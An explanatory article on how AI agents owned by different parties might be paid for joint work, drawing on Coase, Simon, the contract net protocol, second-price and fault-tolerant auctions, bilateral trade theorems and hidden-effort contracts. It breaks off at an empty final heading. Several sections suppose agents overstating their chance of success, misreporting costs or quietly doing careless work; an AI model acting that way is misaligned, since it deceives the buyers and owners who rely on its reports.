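# Paying AI Agents for Joint Work: Bids, Temporary Contracts, Subcontracting and Shared Rewards

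## Human work arrangements and the problem of paying AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools and other programs. When agents that belong to different people or companies do a job together, somebody has to decide whom to pay, how much and on what conditions. Economists have studied that question for human workers since at least the 1930s, and designers of multi-agent systems now borrow from their work. For example, *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses employment and subcontracting as models for a workflow in which language-model agents negotiate payments to one another.

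### A small job with two owners

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a booking application and offers $100 for a working one. She is the buyer. An agent that belongs to a freelance developer takes the job and becomes the contractor. Building the application costs the developer $40 in computing. It also needs testing, which this agent does badly: a proper test would cost another $30. A second agent, whose owner is a software company, specialises in testing and could do the same work for $10. If the contractor hires it as a subcontractor, the whole job costs $50 instead of $70. (The figures are illustrative.)

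The two owners, or agents acting for them, have to settle several things before they can realize the $20 saving. The contractor has to find the tester and check that it is competent, which the tester's own description does not prove. They have to agree on a price, and any price between $10 and $30 leaves both sides better off than no deal. They need proof of delivery, since a report that lists no errors looks the same whether the tester ran every test or none. They also have to divide the surplus, nearly all of which goes to the developer at a price of $12 and to the software company at $28. The work itself does not determine how to divide it. A fixed price between two parties settles the division, but with three or more agents, or a payment that depends on the result, the division has to be worked out separately.

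Researchers have already built test environments for paid work between agents. *GHIssueMarket* (2024) describes a simulated market in which software agents auction and bid on GitHub issues (bug reports and requests on a site that hosts code) and pay each other in instant cryptocurrency micropayments. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues imagine a robot that pays another robot nearby for the time and energy a task takes, while a third agent charges a fee to advise on whether the price is fair.

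### Employment, subcontracting and temporary collaboration

The developer could solve the problem by hiring a tester. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) distinguishes a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, from an employment contract, which fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the task within limits. The paper models when a rational party would prefer employment and what limits that party would then put on the employer's authority.

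Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, turned Simon's trade-off into a laboratory game with human subjects. A worker can do one of three tasks. The tasks' values depend on which of two equally likely situations arises, and neither side knows the situation when they sign the contract.

| Task | Cost to worker | Revenue, situation 1 | Revenue, situation 2 | Surplus, situation 1 | Surplus, situation 2 |
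|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 30 | 160 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 3 | 130 | 190 | 230 | 60 | 100 |

If the employer and worker must fix the task in advance, their best choice is task 2, with an average surplus of 100. If the employer instead waits and then picks the task with the highest surplus, the surplus is 160 every time. But task 3 always brings the employer 30 more in revenue than that task, while raising the worker's cost by 130 in one situation and 90 in the other. If the employer always demands task 3, the average surplus falls to 80, below the 100 from the sales contract. So giving the employer authority is worthwhile when nobody can foresee what the job will need, provided that something restrains how the employer uses it.

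Subcontracting applies the sales contract to part of a larger job. The developer pays for a specified result, such as a report showing that every button works and that 500 simultaneous bookings do not crash the server, and leaves the method to the tester. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) notes that contractors are commonly paid a guaranteed sum to perform certain acts without direction. The weakness of this arrangement is that the contract does not cover anything the specification leaves out.

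In a temporary collaboration, the parties join for one project and share what it brings in, as musicians may share the takings of a concert, instead of buying each other's work. Suppose the tester takes 20% of the shopkeeper's $100 instead of a fixed $20. If there is an 80% chance that she accepts the application, the tester can expect $16 on average, and it loses the $10 it spent on computing if she refuses. This gives the tester a stake in her decision, but also a reason to keep quiet about a fault she is unlikely to notice, which an outside tester on a fixed fee would not have.

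### Why a firm replaces a market

Prices can direct work, but Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. The parties have to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits. A manager can then order a worker to move from one department to another without any change in relative prices. The single contract saves the most when the buyer wants a long arrangement and cannot yet say what the work will be.

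In the booking application example, one round of outside testing saves $20, so it is still worthwhile if finding and checking the tester costs $5. If the developer instead wants a test after each of forty small changes, and each test saves 50 cents but costs $1 to arrange, the tests would save $20 in total but cost $40 to arrange. The developer should either agree on one contract for the whole series or run his own testing agent.

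Organising work inside a firm also costs something, and the cost rises as managers take on more transactions and make more mistakes. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market or leaving it to another firm.

Coase observed that most inventions change the cost of organising as well as the cost of trading, so the telephone would shrink firms only if it reduced the cost of trading more. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which can search and bargain at very little cost but can also help run a large organisation. Low search and bargaining costs therefore don't show that agents will replace firms with markets. The costs of trading also don't all fall together. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe the evaluation of AI output as noisy and costly, and often itself done by AI. Two agents may agree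 on a price in a second but still find it expensive to verify that one of them did the work.

### Five terms

A transfer is a payment from one party to another that creates no value itself. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way.

Quasi-linear utility is the assumption that an agent's payoff is its value for the outcome plus the money it receives:

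payoff = value of the outcome to the agent + transfer received

At a price of $20, the tester's payoff is −$10 + $20 = $10. The contractor avoids $30 of testing and pays $20, so its payoff is also $10. The two payoffs add up to the $20 surplus whatever the price, because the price cancels out. Economists like the assumption because it lets them work out which outcome is best for everyone together before deciding who pays. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen apply it to AI agents by defining an agent's payoff as payment minus cost. The assumption fails if an agent has a goal it would not give up for any sum, or if its owner values an extra dollar less the more he already has.

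An externality is a benefit or harm that one agent's action causes to others and that is not yet included in any price. For example, the tester's traffic might slow a server that a stranger's agent is also using.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully or acting as intended. Paying the tester whatever cost it reports is not incentive compatible, since it can report $25 when its cost is $10. If the tester instead gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $20, it gains nothing by lying and accepts whenever its real cost is below $20, so the offer is incentive compatible.

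Budget balance means that payments to the agents add up to no more than the money available. If the shopkeeper pays $100, a scheme that promises $75 to the builder and $30 to the tester is $5 short, and somebody else must pay the difference.

### Two remedies for externalities

Suppose the tester sends its traffic to the shared server during the day, which costs the stranger's agent $6 in delays. Waiting until night would cost the tester only $4, so the tests should move to the night, but the tester has no reason to move them.

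One remedy, which goes back to Arthur Pigou, is to tax a harmful act by the amount of damage it does. His *The Economics of Welfare* shaped how most later economists approached the problem. If daytime testing is taxed at $6, the tester waits, because waiting costs it less than the tax. If waiting cost it $8, it would pay the tax and test during the day, which would also be the better result because waiting would cost more than the damage. The tax works if whoever sets it knows how much damage the act does.

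Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this view one-sided. Protecting the stranger harms the tester and leaving the tester alone harms the stranger, so the aim should be to avoid the larger harm. His remedy was to let the two bargain. In his example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a farmer's crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Adding a third steer raises the yearly loss from 3 tons to 6. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

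The server dispute has the same result. If the stranger has a right to an undisturbed server, the tester would have to offer at least $6 to save $4, so the tester waits until night. If the tester has the right to send traffic at any time, the stranger pays the tester between $4 and $6 to wait. The tests run at night in both cases, but the stranger pays only in the second.

Bargaining can also find solutions that compensation alone would miss. In Coase's example, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and cattle destroy $3 of it. With full compensation, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting. But he would leave the land fallow for anything over $2, and the cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 to avoid compensating him, so both gain if they agree on a payment between those amounts.

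This holds only under two conditions that Coase set out. The parties must know who holds which right, because they cannot trade a right that nobody has defined. Trading must also cost less than the gain from it, including the cost of finding each other, negotiating, drawing up terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. In the server case, the gain from a bargain is $2. If arranging it costs $3, there will be no bargain, and the traffic will stay in the daytime if the tester holds the right. The starting allocation of rights then decides what happens as well as who pays. Coase allowed that government regulation might do better than bargaining when smoke reaches thousands of households, though he warned that regulators also have costs and make mistakes. A firm that owns both sides of a dispute needs no bargain, so a company that ran both the tester and the delayed agent would just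 reschedule the tests.

Coase also noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to collect a bigger payment for shrinking it. He treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries to an agreement, with no effect on the final outcome. That is persuasive for two neighbours who will still be there next year, but much less so for software that can begin a nuisance at almost no cost, collect payment for stopping, and move on to a stranger.

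### What human arrangements take for granted

Bartling and colleagues tested how much the use of employment contracts depends on people recognising one another. In one version of their game, participants got new random identification numbers each period, so employers carried no reputation. Employers promised in 98.2% of their employment offers not to impose the costly task, then imposed it in roughly half of the cases. Workers became wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40%. In another version the numbers stayed fixed, so workers could refuse employers who had cheated them. Abuse became much rarer, and more than 80% of contracts were employment contracts. The employer's lasting identity made the difference here, so buyers of agents' work need a track record as much as the agents do. Some employers behaved fairly even when nobody could recognise them, but a market of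 agents cannot count on that.

Contracts between people depend on several things that mostly go unmentioned, including reputation. Simon (1991) argued in *Organizations and Markets* that explanations of organisations based only on contracts, information and opportunism are seriously incomplete, because they leave out authority, coordination and identification (workers' habit of taking the organisation's goals as their own).

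| Condition | What it does in human arrangements | Does an AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce working time | In employment, the wage buys hours that the worker cannot sell to anyone else | Only indirectly. An owner can run many copies at once, and the scarce thing is computing power |
| Lasting identity | In employment and repeat subcontracting, cheating costs a party its future business | Only if someone builds one. An owner can start afresh under a new name |
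| Legal liability | In subcontracting, a buyer can sue over work not delivered; partners can sue over their shares | Not by itself. A claim has to reach the owner or the provider, the company that runs the model |
| Need of income | In all three, losing the pay hurts | No. The money goes to the owner or provider, and the agent does not live on it |
| Shared norms | In employment and temporary collaboration, common sense fills the gaps in the agreement | In part, through training. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think agents lack an inherent layer of values and standards for ambiguous cases |

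Most of the differences in the right-hand column arise because owners can copy, replace and reconfigure their agents. A good human tester can charge more when she is in demand, but the owner of a good testing agent can start ten more, and competition between owners pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Replacement makes track records unreliable, because an owner can build a reputation with a good model and then switch to a cheaper one under the same name. A buyer may not notice until the work gets worse.

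Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen count it as an advantage that designers can program or train what an agent pursues, which no employer can do with a worker. An owner who wants his own agents to cooperate will usually find it cheaper to rewrite their instructions than to pay them, but he cannot rewrite somebody else's agent. Payment therefore matters mainly between agents with different owners. Even then, it influences the other owner first, and the agent only to the extent that its owner or provider has made it pursue earnings. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their picture of agents as motivated by money rests partly on conflating agents with the companies that provide them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the models themselves respond to money.

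### Prices between agents and prices for models

The $20 that the contractor pays the tester is separate from what the tester's owner pays for the model. Providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text used as the unit of billing. Those prices cover access and computing, regardless of what the work is worth. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that they can even create bad incentives, because payment by the token rewards wordiness and a flat subscription rewards a provider for cutting quality to save costs. Contract design, the branch of economics that deals with paying for results, starts from this problem.

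The provider's bill limits how little the agent can charge. An owner who pays by the token will not let his tester work for less than the $10 of tokens it uses. An owner on a flat subscription pays nothing extra for one more test until he hits the usage limit, so his agent can profitably bid $1 for the same job while the provider bears the computing cost. Two equally efficient testers may therefore offer very different prices because their owners chose different payment plans, and the lower bid does not necessarily come from the agent that uses fewer resources.

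The two prices merge when the provider sells results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon's 2026 guidance, which suggests paying a recruiting agent one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each successful hire. The customer is then like a buyer hiring a contractor, and the provider bears the risk that the computing produces nothing anyone will pay for. Tomašev and colleagues consider linking the two more deliberately, through a separate currency for agents that people could exchange for a computing budget or ordinary money. They would want rules and some human oversight at the point of exchange, so that a crash in the agent economy does not spread directly to the human one.

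## Awarding a task by announcement and bid

An owner who wants to hire somebody else's agent must first find one that can do the job. Many designers start from the procedure in Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), which was designed for a network of processors, or nodes, that share out a large computation without a central controller. The node with a task to hand out is the manager, which resembles a buyer but pays nothing, and the node that carries out the task is the contractor.

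### From announcement to report

Smith's example is a system that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power. Others can process signals but have no sensors, so they need to recruit nodes that have them.

A manager first broadcasts a task announcement. It contains a description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (here, having a sensor and being in the manager's area), the information a bid must include, and a deadline. The description is short because every node in the network may have to read it.

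Each sensor node ranks announcements by distance to the manager, since a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. It sends a bid to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. The manager picks a set of bidders with a good spread of positions and sensor types, and sends each an award. In the example, one node's bid gives its position and lists its three sensors, and the award it receives names two of them.

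The contractor then does the work and sends interim reports with partial results or a final report. The manager can end the contract early, which also ends any subcontracts under it. A contractor may split its task and announce the parts. It then manages those parts while remaining a contractor for the whole, so a hierarchy forms around each job without anyone planning it. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

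Smith added messages for cases where announcing and bidding goes wrong. A manager that receives no bids cannot tell whether every node is busy or none is capable, so it can require nodes to say immediately whether they are busy, ineligible or not interested enough. It should wait if they are busy and relax its conditions if they are ineligible. A manager that has already chosen a node can skip the announcement and offer that node the contract directly. When the network is busy, idle nodes can advertise that they are available instead of waiting for announcements.

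None of these messages contains a price. One side judges a contract by distance and the other by coverage, but all the nodes serve the same system, so a node gains nothing by claiming a sensor it doesn't have. Smith also doubted that a single number could rank tasks by importance, because the nodes would have to agree on what makes a task important, and importance may have several dimensions.

If the nodes belong to different companies, a node may falsely report that it is busy to avoid unattractive work, or exaggerate its abilities to win attractive work. Its owner also wants something in return for the computing.

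### Bidding the marginal cost

Sandholm (1993) adapted the protocol for self-interested agents. His agents represented the dispatch centres of different transport companies, which could hand deliveries to one another for a price. A centre bids its marginal cost, meaning the amount by which the new deliveries would raise its total cost:

marginal cost of T = cost of (current deliveries + T) − cost of current deliveries

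Suppose one centre would save $100 by giving up a delivery. It announces the delivery with a maximum price of $100. A second centre already has a truck going that way and could add the delivery for $60, so it bids $60. The transfer saves $40 in total, and any price between $60 and $100 leaves both centres better off.

A centre's marginal cost depends on the rest of its work. If two deliveries are next door to each other, dropping both saves a whole trip, but dropping only one saves very little because the truck still has to go there. Sandholm therefore let centres bundle deliveries into one announcement. A centre with outstanding bids can't be sure of its marginal cost, because it doesn't yet know which bids it will win. It can bid high enough to cover the worst case, or assume it will win none and base its bid on its current routes.

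Sandholm tested the system with five centres in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another, using a week of real vehicle and delivery data. The centres estimated their costs with a quick approximation and assumed that their outstanding bids would fail. Bids were binding, so a centre sometimes had to take a delivery that lost it money. Total transport costs still fell considerably.

But the test did not show that a company would want to bid honestly. Sandholm set each price halfway between the announced maximum and the bid, which gives $80 in the example above. If the second centre bids $90 instead of $60, it gets $95. The first centre is tempted to announce a maximum below its true saving. Sandholm thought that paying the winner its own bid would be closer to real competition, but a centre that bids its marginal cost would then make no profit, so it would have little reason to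 bid honestly.

### A second-price auction

The buyer can remove the temptation by making the price independent of the winner's own bid. Suppose testing an application would cost three agents $30, $45 and $60, and each knows only its own cost. Under the second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid honestly, the $30 agent wins, gets $45 and makes a $15 profit.

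A bidder does best to bid its true cost, c, because its bid affects only whether it wins. If it wins, it is paid m, the lowest of the other bids, regardless of what it bid.

| | It bids below m and wins | It bids above m and loses |
|---|---|---|
| m is higher than c | Gains m − c | Gains 0 |
| m is lower than c | Loses c − m | Gains 0 |

A bid of c wins in the first row, where the bidder is better off winning, and loses in the second, where it is better off losing. If m equals c, the bidder makes nothing either way. An honest bid therefore gives the best available result in every case, and the bidder doesn't need to know or guess m.

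For the agent whose cost is $30, m is $45. It gets $45 whether it bids $20, $30 or $40, but loses the job if it bids $50. For the agent whose cost is $45, m is $30. It could win by bidding $29, but it would then receive $30 for work that costs it $45.

The buyer also needs a price limit, because the second-lowest bid may be more than the work is worth. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which the buyer sets a reserve price equal to its own value for the task. If the test is worth $40 to the buyer, the $30 agent gets $40 instead of $45, and if it is worth only $25, nobody gets the job. The reserve works like one more competing bid, so agents still do best by bidding their true costs. The proof assumes that bidders act separately, so it does not cover bidding rings.

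Under a first-price rule, the buyer pays the winner its own bid. The $30 agent would now like to bid $44, but it doesn't know that the next bid is $45. If it guesses too high and bids $50 while the second agent bids $48, the work goes to an agent that needs $15 more to do it.

How much a bidder should add to its cost depends on how many rivals it has and what it believes about their costs. Suppose all three agents know that each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $90, independently of the others. In equilibrium, each adds one third of the difference between its cost and $90, so the bids are $50, $60 and $70. The buyer pays the lowest bid, $50, whereas it would pay $45 under the second-price rule. Under these assumptions, the buyer pays $45 under either rule when averaged over all possible costs, but the second-price rule saves the agents from having to guess how much to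 add.

### When the cheapest agent is the least reliable

A second-price auction on cost alone works when every bidder would deliver the same thing. Porter and colleagues studied the case where each agent also has its own chance of failing that only the agent knows. In their example, a completed task is worth 210 to the buyer.

| Agent | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
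|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 should get the task, since 0.9 × 210 − 60 = 129. An auction on cost alone would give it to agent 1, which fails half the time.

If the buyer asked each agent for its chance of success as well as its cost, every agent would have an incentive to overstate that chance. Porter and colleagues describe a case in which agents have no costs and the buyer picks the one that claims to be most reliable, paying a fixed sum on success. Each agent claims to be certain of success, because a false claim improves its chance of being picked and carries no penalty. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) confirms that adding reported success chances to an ordinary second-price auction also fails. The standard payment formula would use the winner's own claim to calculate how much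 value it had added.

Porter and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the claim with the result. The task goes to the agent with the highest expected value minus cost, according to the reports. The payment is then:

payment = value of the task if it succeeds, or 0 if it fails − the best expected surplus available without the winner

Without agent 3, the buyer would have used agent 2, for a surplus of 110. Agent 3 therefore gets 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays a fine of 110 if it fails. On average it makes 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19, which is the difference between its surplus of 129 and agent 2's 110. If no agent can fail, the rule is the same as the second-price auction.

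Suppose agent 1 falsely claims that it is certain to succeed. Its apparent surplus is 210 − 30 = 180, so it wins the task. The best alternative is now agent 3's 129, so agent 1 gets 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. Its real success rate is 50%, so it loses 54 on average after its cost of 30. The false claim won it the task but did not change the payment, much as a low bid in a second-price auction wins work without raising the price.

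The buyer ends up with 110 whether agent 3 succeeds or fails. If agent 3 succeeds, the buyer receives a task worth 210 and pays 100, and if it fails, the buyer receives nothing and collects the fine. The contractor bears all the risk, and its owner loses 170 on a failure, counting the computing. Collecting the fine requires a deposit or an owner with a reachable bank account. Porter and colleagues called such fines possibly undesirable and said they did not know how to avoid them in general. Adding a flat sum large enough to cover every loss would make the scheme far too expensive.

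The owner must also be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings showed in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that the mechanism applies if and only if agents are risk-neutral. Risk neutrality is plausible for a company with ten thousand small contracts, but less so for a freelance developer whose agent could lose a month's income on one contract.

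Porter and colleagues found that a buyer who can verify each agent's costs after the work can avoid the large losses and keep nearly all of the surplus. This could suit AI agents better than human workers, since a provider's bill records the tokens used, but the buyer would need to get the bill from somebody other than the agent's owner. The payment rule assumes that agents fully attempt the task. Porter and colleagues say that many of their results still hold if agents can fail on purpose, but hidden effort is otherwise a separate problem.

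Setting payments is harder when a buyer needs several tasks done together. Suppose an application is worth $3 if it is both built and tested, and nothing otherwise. Only one agent can build it and only one other can test it. Each may have a cost of either $0 or $2. If the builder's cost is $2 and the tester's is $0, the job is worth doing, so the builder must get at least $2. A builder with no costs could also claim a cost of $2, so it too must get at least $2 to report honestly. The same goes for the tester. When neither has any costs, the buyer therefore pays at least $4 for something worth $3. Porter and colleagues proved that no mechanism can always prevent such a loss while keeping reports honest, participation voluntary and the allocation of work as valuable as possible.

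### When the buyer has a secret too

A buyer can also gain by misstating what a job is worth to it. In the second-price auction above, a buyer who values the test at $80 pays $45 if it is honest, but only $35 if it claims its limit is $35. If the cheapest agent's cost had been $40, the same claim would have prevented a worthwhile deal.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this cannot be fixed by a cleverer procedure. They considered one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows only their own valuation. If neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no mechanism can guarantee all of the following:

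- the two trade whenever the buyer values the work at more than it costs the seller
- each does best by reporting honestly
- each expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out
- nobody outside the deal has to add money

Applying the second-price idea to both sides of a deal leaves a shortfall. In the booking example, outside testing saves the contractor $30 and costs the tester $10. To keep the contractor honest, the price it pays should depend only on the tester's report, so it pays $10. To keep the tester honest, the price it receives should depend only on the contractor's report, so it receives $30. Both then have good reason to tell the truth, but somebody has to supply the missing $20, which is the entire gain from the deal. Other payment rules can reduce the shortfall, but none can remove it in general. Letting a platform lose money on some deals and recover it on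 others doesn't help either, because the theorem holds even under the budget condition in Wang (2022), which only requires the mechanism to avoid losing money on average.

A designer therefore has to give something up, and the simplest choice is to lose some good deals. A take-it-or-leave-it price of $20 needs no subsidy, but a tester with a cost of $22 will refuse a contractor that would save $30. A platform could instead pay the subsidy, if it has another source of income. It could also make participation compulsory once an owner has joined, so that an agent must sometimes accept a bad deal for the sake of the good ones. Letting agents lie doesn't help by itself. If they lie in a predictable way, a designer could build the lies into the mechanism and get the same result from honest reports, so the same limit applies.

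The theorem matters less in a large market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) summarises earlier work showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. With hundreds of interchangeable testers, no single tester can move the price much by lying. This is little help to owners who want a rare skill. The theorem also assumes quasi-linear utility. The paper drops that assumption and finds that efficient trade can be possible, for instance when the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on what they privately know. An agent designed to maximise payment minus cost satisfies the assumption, so this exception is less likely to apply to it.

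### Versions for language-model agents

In COALESCE, a framework from Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), an agent splits its task into parts and decides for each one whether to do it or hire another agent. Contractors quote a price. The client adds to each quote Coase's costs of using a market: the costs of delay, moving data and fitting the result into the rest of the work, plus an allowance for the risk of relying on an unfamiliar contractor. It then compares the total with its own computing cost.

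The client must also judge whether a contractor has the right skill. A contractor can publish a structured description that lists its abilities and how to reach it, such as the Agent Card in Google's protocol for communication between agents. Such cards are clear but rigid. A representation learned from an agent's past behaviour captures more, but it is hard to interpret or price. COALESCE, by Bhatt and colleagues, uses a hybrid skill representation.

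Bhatt and colleagues ran 239 simulations, in which outsourcing cut costs by 41.8% on average. They also ran 240 real tasks of four types with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. Outsourcing saved 20.3% on these tasks when the client occasionally chose at random instead of taking the option that looked best, but only 1.9% when it never did. Bhatt and colleagues consider this dependence on random choices a critical weakness of their decision rule. It suggests that comparing quotes and skills missed most of the worthwhile deals, and that the client found them by trying contractors out. These percentages measure cost, and a cheaper result is not always as good.

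*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a design for a central auction platform that has had no comparable test. It is modelled on the exchanges that auction advertising space while a web page loads, usually by a second-price rule and within 100 milliseconds. The bidders are hubs that each coordinate a team of agents. In one illustration, a user wants a business trip to Beijing for at most $3,000. Three hubs offer different flights and hotels, and each bid includes a total cost, a platform fee and a success rate between 85% and 95%. The exchange ranks the bids and selects one.

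If a hub can state its own success rate and faces no penalty for being wrong, it has the same reason to exaggerate as Porter's agents. Yang and colleagues propose that the platform keep an evolving profile of each agent, listing its abilities and its measured success rate and speed in a format that allows comparison. These measurements are better evidence than a hub's own claim, as long as the owner has not swapped the model since they were taken.

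A single success rate can mislead even if nobody cheats. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Priced Micro-Markets*, give the example of a translation agent that is excellent on technical documents but poor on colloquial text. They also note that a model's answer might be worth $0.001 while a conventional payment costs $0.30 to process. Auctioning such small jobs makes sense only if payments are much cheaper to process or the agents settle many jobs at once.

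### Agents' estimates of their own cost and success

The proofs for both auctions assume that an agent knows its own cost, and the proof for the second also assumes that it knows its chance of success. Sandholm's dispatch centres had trouble working out their costs, even though they only had to plan truck routes. A language-model agent may not know how many attempts a task will take until it has made them. Bhatt and colleagues describe such agents as inherently unpredictable and note that errors can build up over a long task.

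Errors in cost estimates hurt bidders even if they cancel out on average. Suppose three agents each need $40 of computing for a job but estimate $25, $35 and $60, which average $40. If they bid their estimates, the lowest bidder wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of $35, and loses $5. An auction tends to select the bidder that most underestimated the work, so the proof that honest bidding is best no longer applies. An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable should bid more than it estimates.

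Under payment by result, overconfidence about success costs the owner money. If agent 3 in Porter's example believes its chance of success is 90% when it is really 60%, it still wins the task but loses 44 on average instead of making 19. The buyer still receives its 110. If the payment were fixed, the buyer would bear the cost of failures, and the owner would have no financial reason to correct the estimate.

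An owner can check an agent's forecasts by recording them before each job and comparing them with the computing bill and the share of jobs that succeed. The comparison has to cover the kind of work the agent will bid on, because an agent that accurately predicts its success at testing small websites may misjudge its chances with a banking system. The owner also has to repeat the check when the agent's model changes, because the new model's costs and failures may differ.

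## Paying for results when effort is hidden

An auction chooses a contractor and sets a price, but it does not make the contractor work carefully. If the buyer cannot see the work in progress, the contractor can cut corners and blame any failure on bad luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Their main remedy is an outcome-based contract, which ties payment to the result because the buyer can observe it.

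### The hidden-action model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard model. The contractor secretly picks one of several actions. Each action has a cost, which the contractor bears, and a known probability of leading to each possible outcome. Each outcome is worth a known amount to the buyer. Before the work starts, the buyer commits to a payment for every outcome. Both sides are risk-neutral, and their average payoffs follow from the expected pay:

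expected pay = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × payment for it)

contractor's payoff = expected pay − cost of the action

buyer's payoff = expected value of the outcome − expected pay

A contract meant to bring about a particular action must satisfy three constraints:

- Participation: the contractor expects to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing.
- Incentive: the contractor expects to do at least as well with the intended action as with any other.
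- Limited liability: no payment is negative, so the buyer cannot fine the contractor.

Suppose a working application is worth $100 to the shopkeeper and a failed one is worth nothing. The contractor can build it in two ways.

| Action | Cost to contractor | Chance of success | Expected value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | $10 | 90% | $90 | $80 |
| Careless work | $0 | 50% | $50 | $50 |

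A flat fee of $20 leaves the contractor with $10 if it is careful and $20 if it is careless, so it will be careless. The shopkeeper should instead pay a bonus, b, only if the application works. Careful work then pays at least as well as careless work if:

0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.5b

0.4b ≥ 10

b ≥ 25

At exactly $25 the contractor is indifferent between careful and careless work, and economists assume that it then does what the shopkeeper prefers (an extra cent would make it prefer careful work too). Its expected pay is 0.9 × $25 = $22.50 for work that costs it $10. The shopkeeper expects to keep $90 − $22.50 = $67.50. If she offered no incentive, she would pay nothing, get careless work and expect to keep $50.

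If she could see the effort, she would pay $10 for careful work and keep $80. Because she can't, she pays another $12.50, which the contractor keeps as profit. She can't bargain this away, because a contractor offered a $25 bonus can earn $12.50 on average by being careless, so careful work has to pay at least that much on top of its cost.

The contractor earns this profit because its liability is limited. If the shopkeeper could pay $12.50 for success and collect $12.50 for failure, the difference would still be $25, but the average payment would be only $10. Porter's auction also used fines, and they are just as hard to collect here. In the extreme case, which economists call selling the firm, the contractor pays $80 up front and keeps the whole $100 if the application works. It then treats the job as its own, but few owners would accept the risk of losing the $80.

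The smallest bonus that works in a case like this is the extra cost of careful work divided by the increase in the chance of success. It grows quickly when effort does little to raise that chance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a worker looking for gold. Effort costs 10, as it does above, but the bonus has to be at least 100, which implies that effort raises the chance of a rich find by only ten percentage points. Rauba and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a supervisor agent that delegates to specialised agents and can't see how hard they work.

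Sometimes the bonus is not worth paying. If the application were worth only $50, careful work would add $20 of expected value at a cost of $10, so it would still be worth doing. But the shopkeeper would have to pay $22.50 to get careful work, so she would do better to accept careless work.

### A bonus for the best result or a share of every result

With more than two outcomes, the best contract can look strange. Dütting and colleagues give an example where the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the buyer.

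| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The buyer does best by paying 3 for the top result and nothing for the middle one. High effort then earns the contractor 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, the same as moderate effort, and the buyer expects to keep 3.5. The middle result has some value to the buyer, but it is three times as likely after moderate effort as after high effort, so paying for it would reward moderate effort more than high effort.

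A computer can find the best contract by solving one linear program for each action. But a small error in the probabilities it uses can change the answer a lot. The best contract sometimes pays less for a better result.

A linear contract avoids these oddities by giving the contractor a fixed share of the result's value. In this example, the buyer earns less with a linear contract, only 3 even at the best share, but doesn't need to know as much. Dütting and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Carroll that a linear contract gives the buyer the best worst-case guarantee when the buyer knows only some of the contractor's possible actions.

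The shopkeeper's $25 bonus, which is also a 25% share, shows why. Careful work earns the contractor $12.50 after costs. If the contractor has another method that she doesn't know about, it will use that method only if it expects to earn at least $12.50 after costs that way too. Since the contractor receives a quarter of the value, the method must produce at least $50 on average, which leaves her at least $37.50. This protection is useful to buyers of AI work, who rarely know every model and setting a contractor could use.

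### Hidden models and hidden tokens

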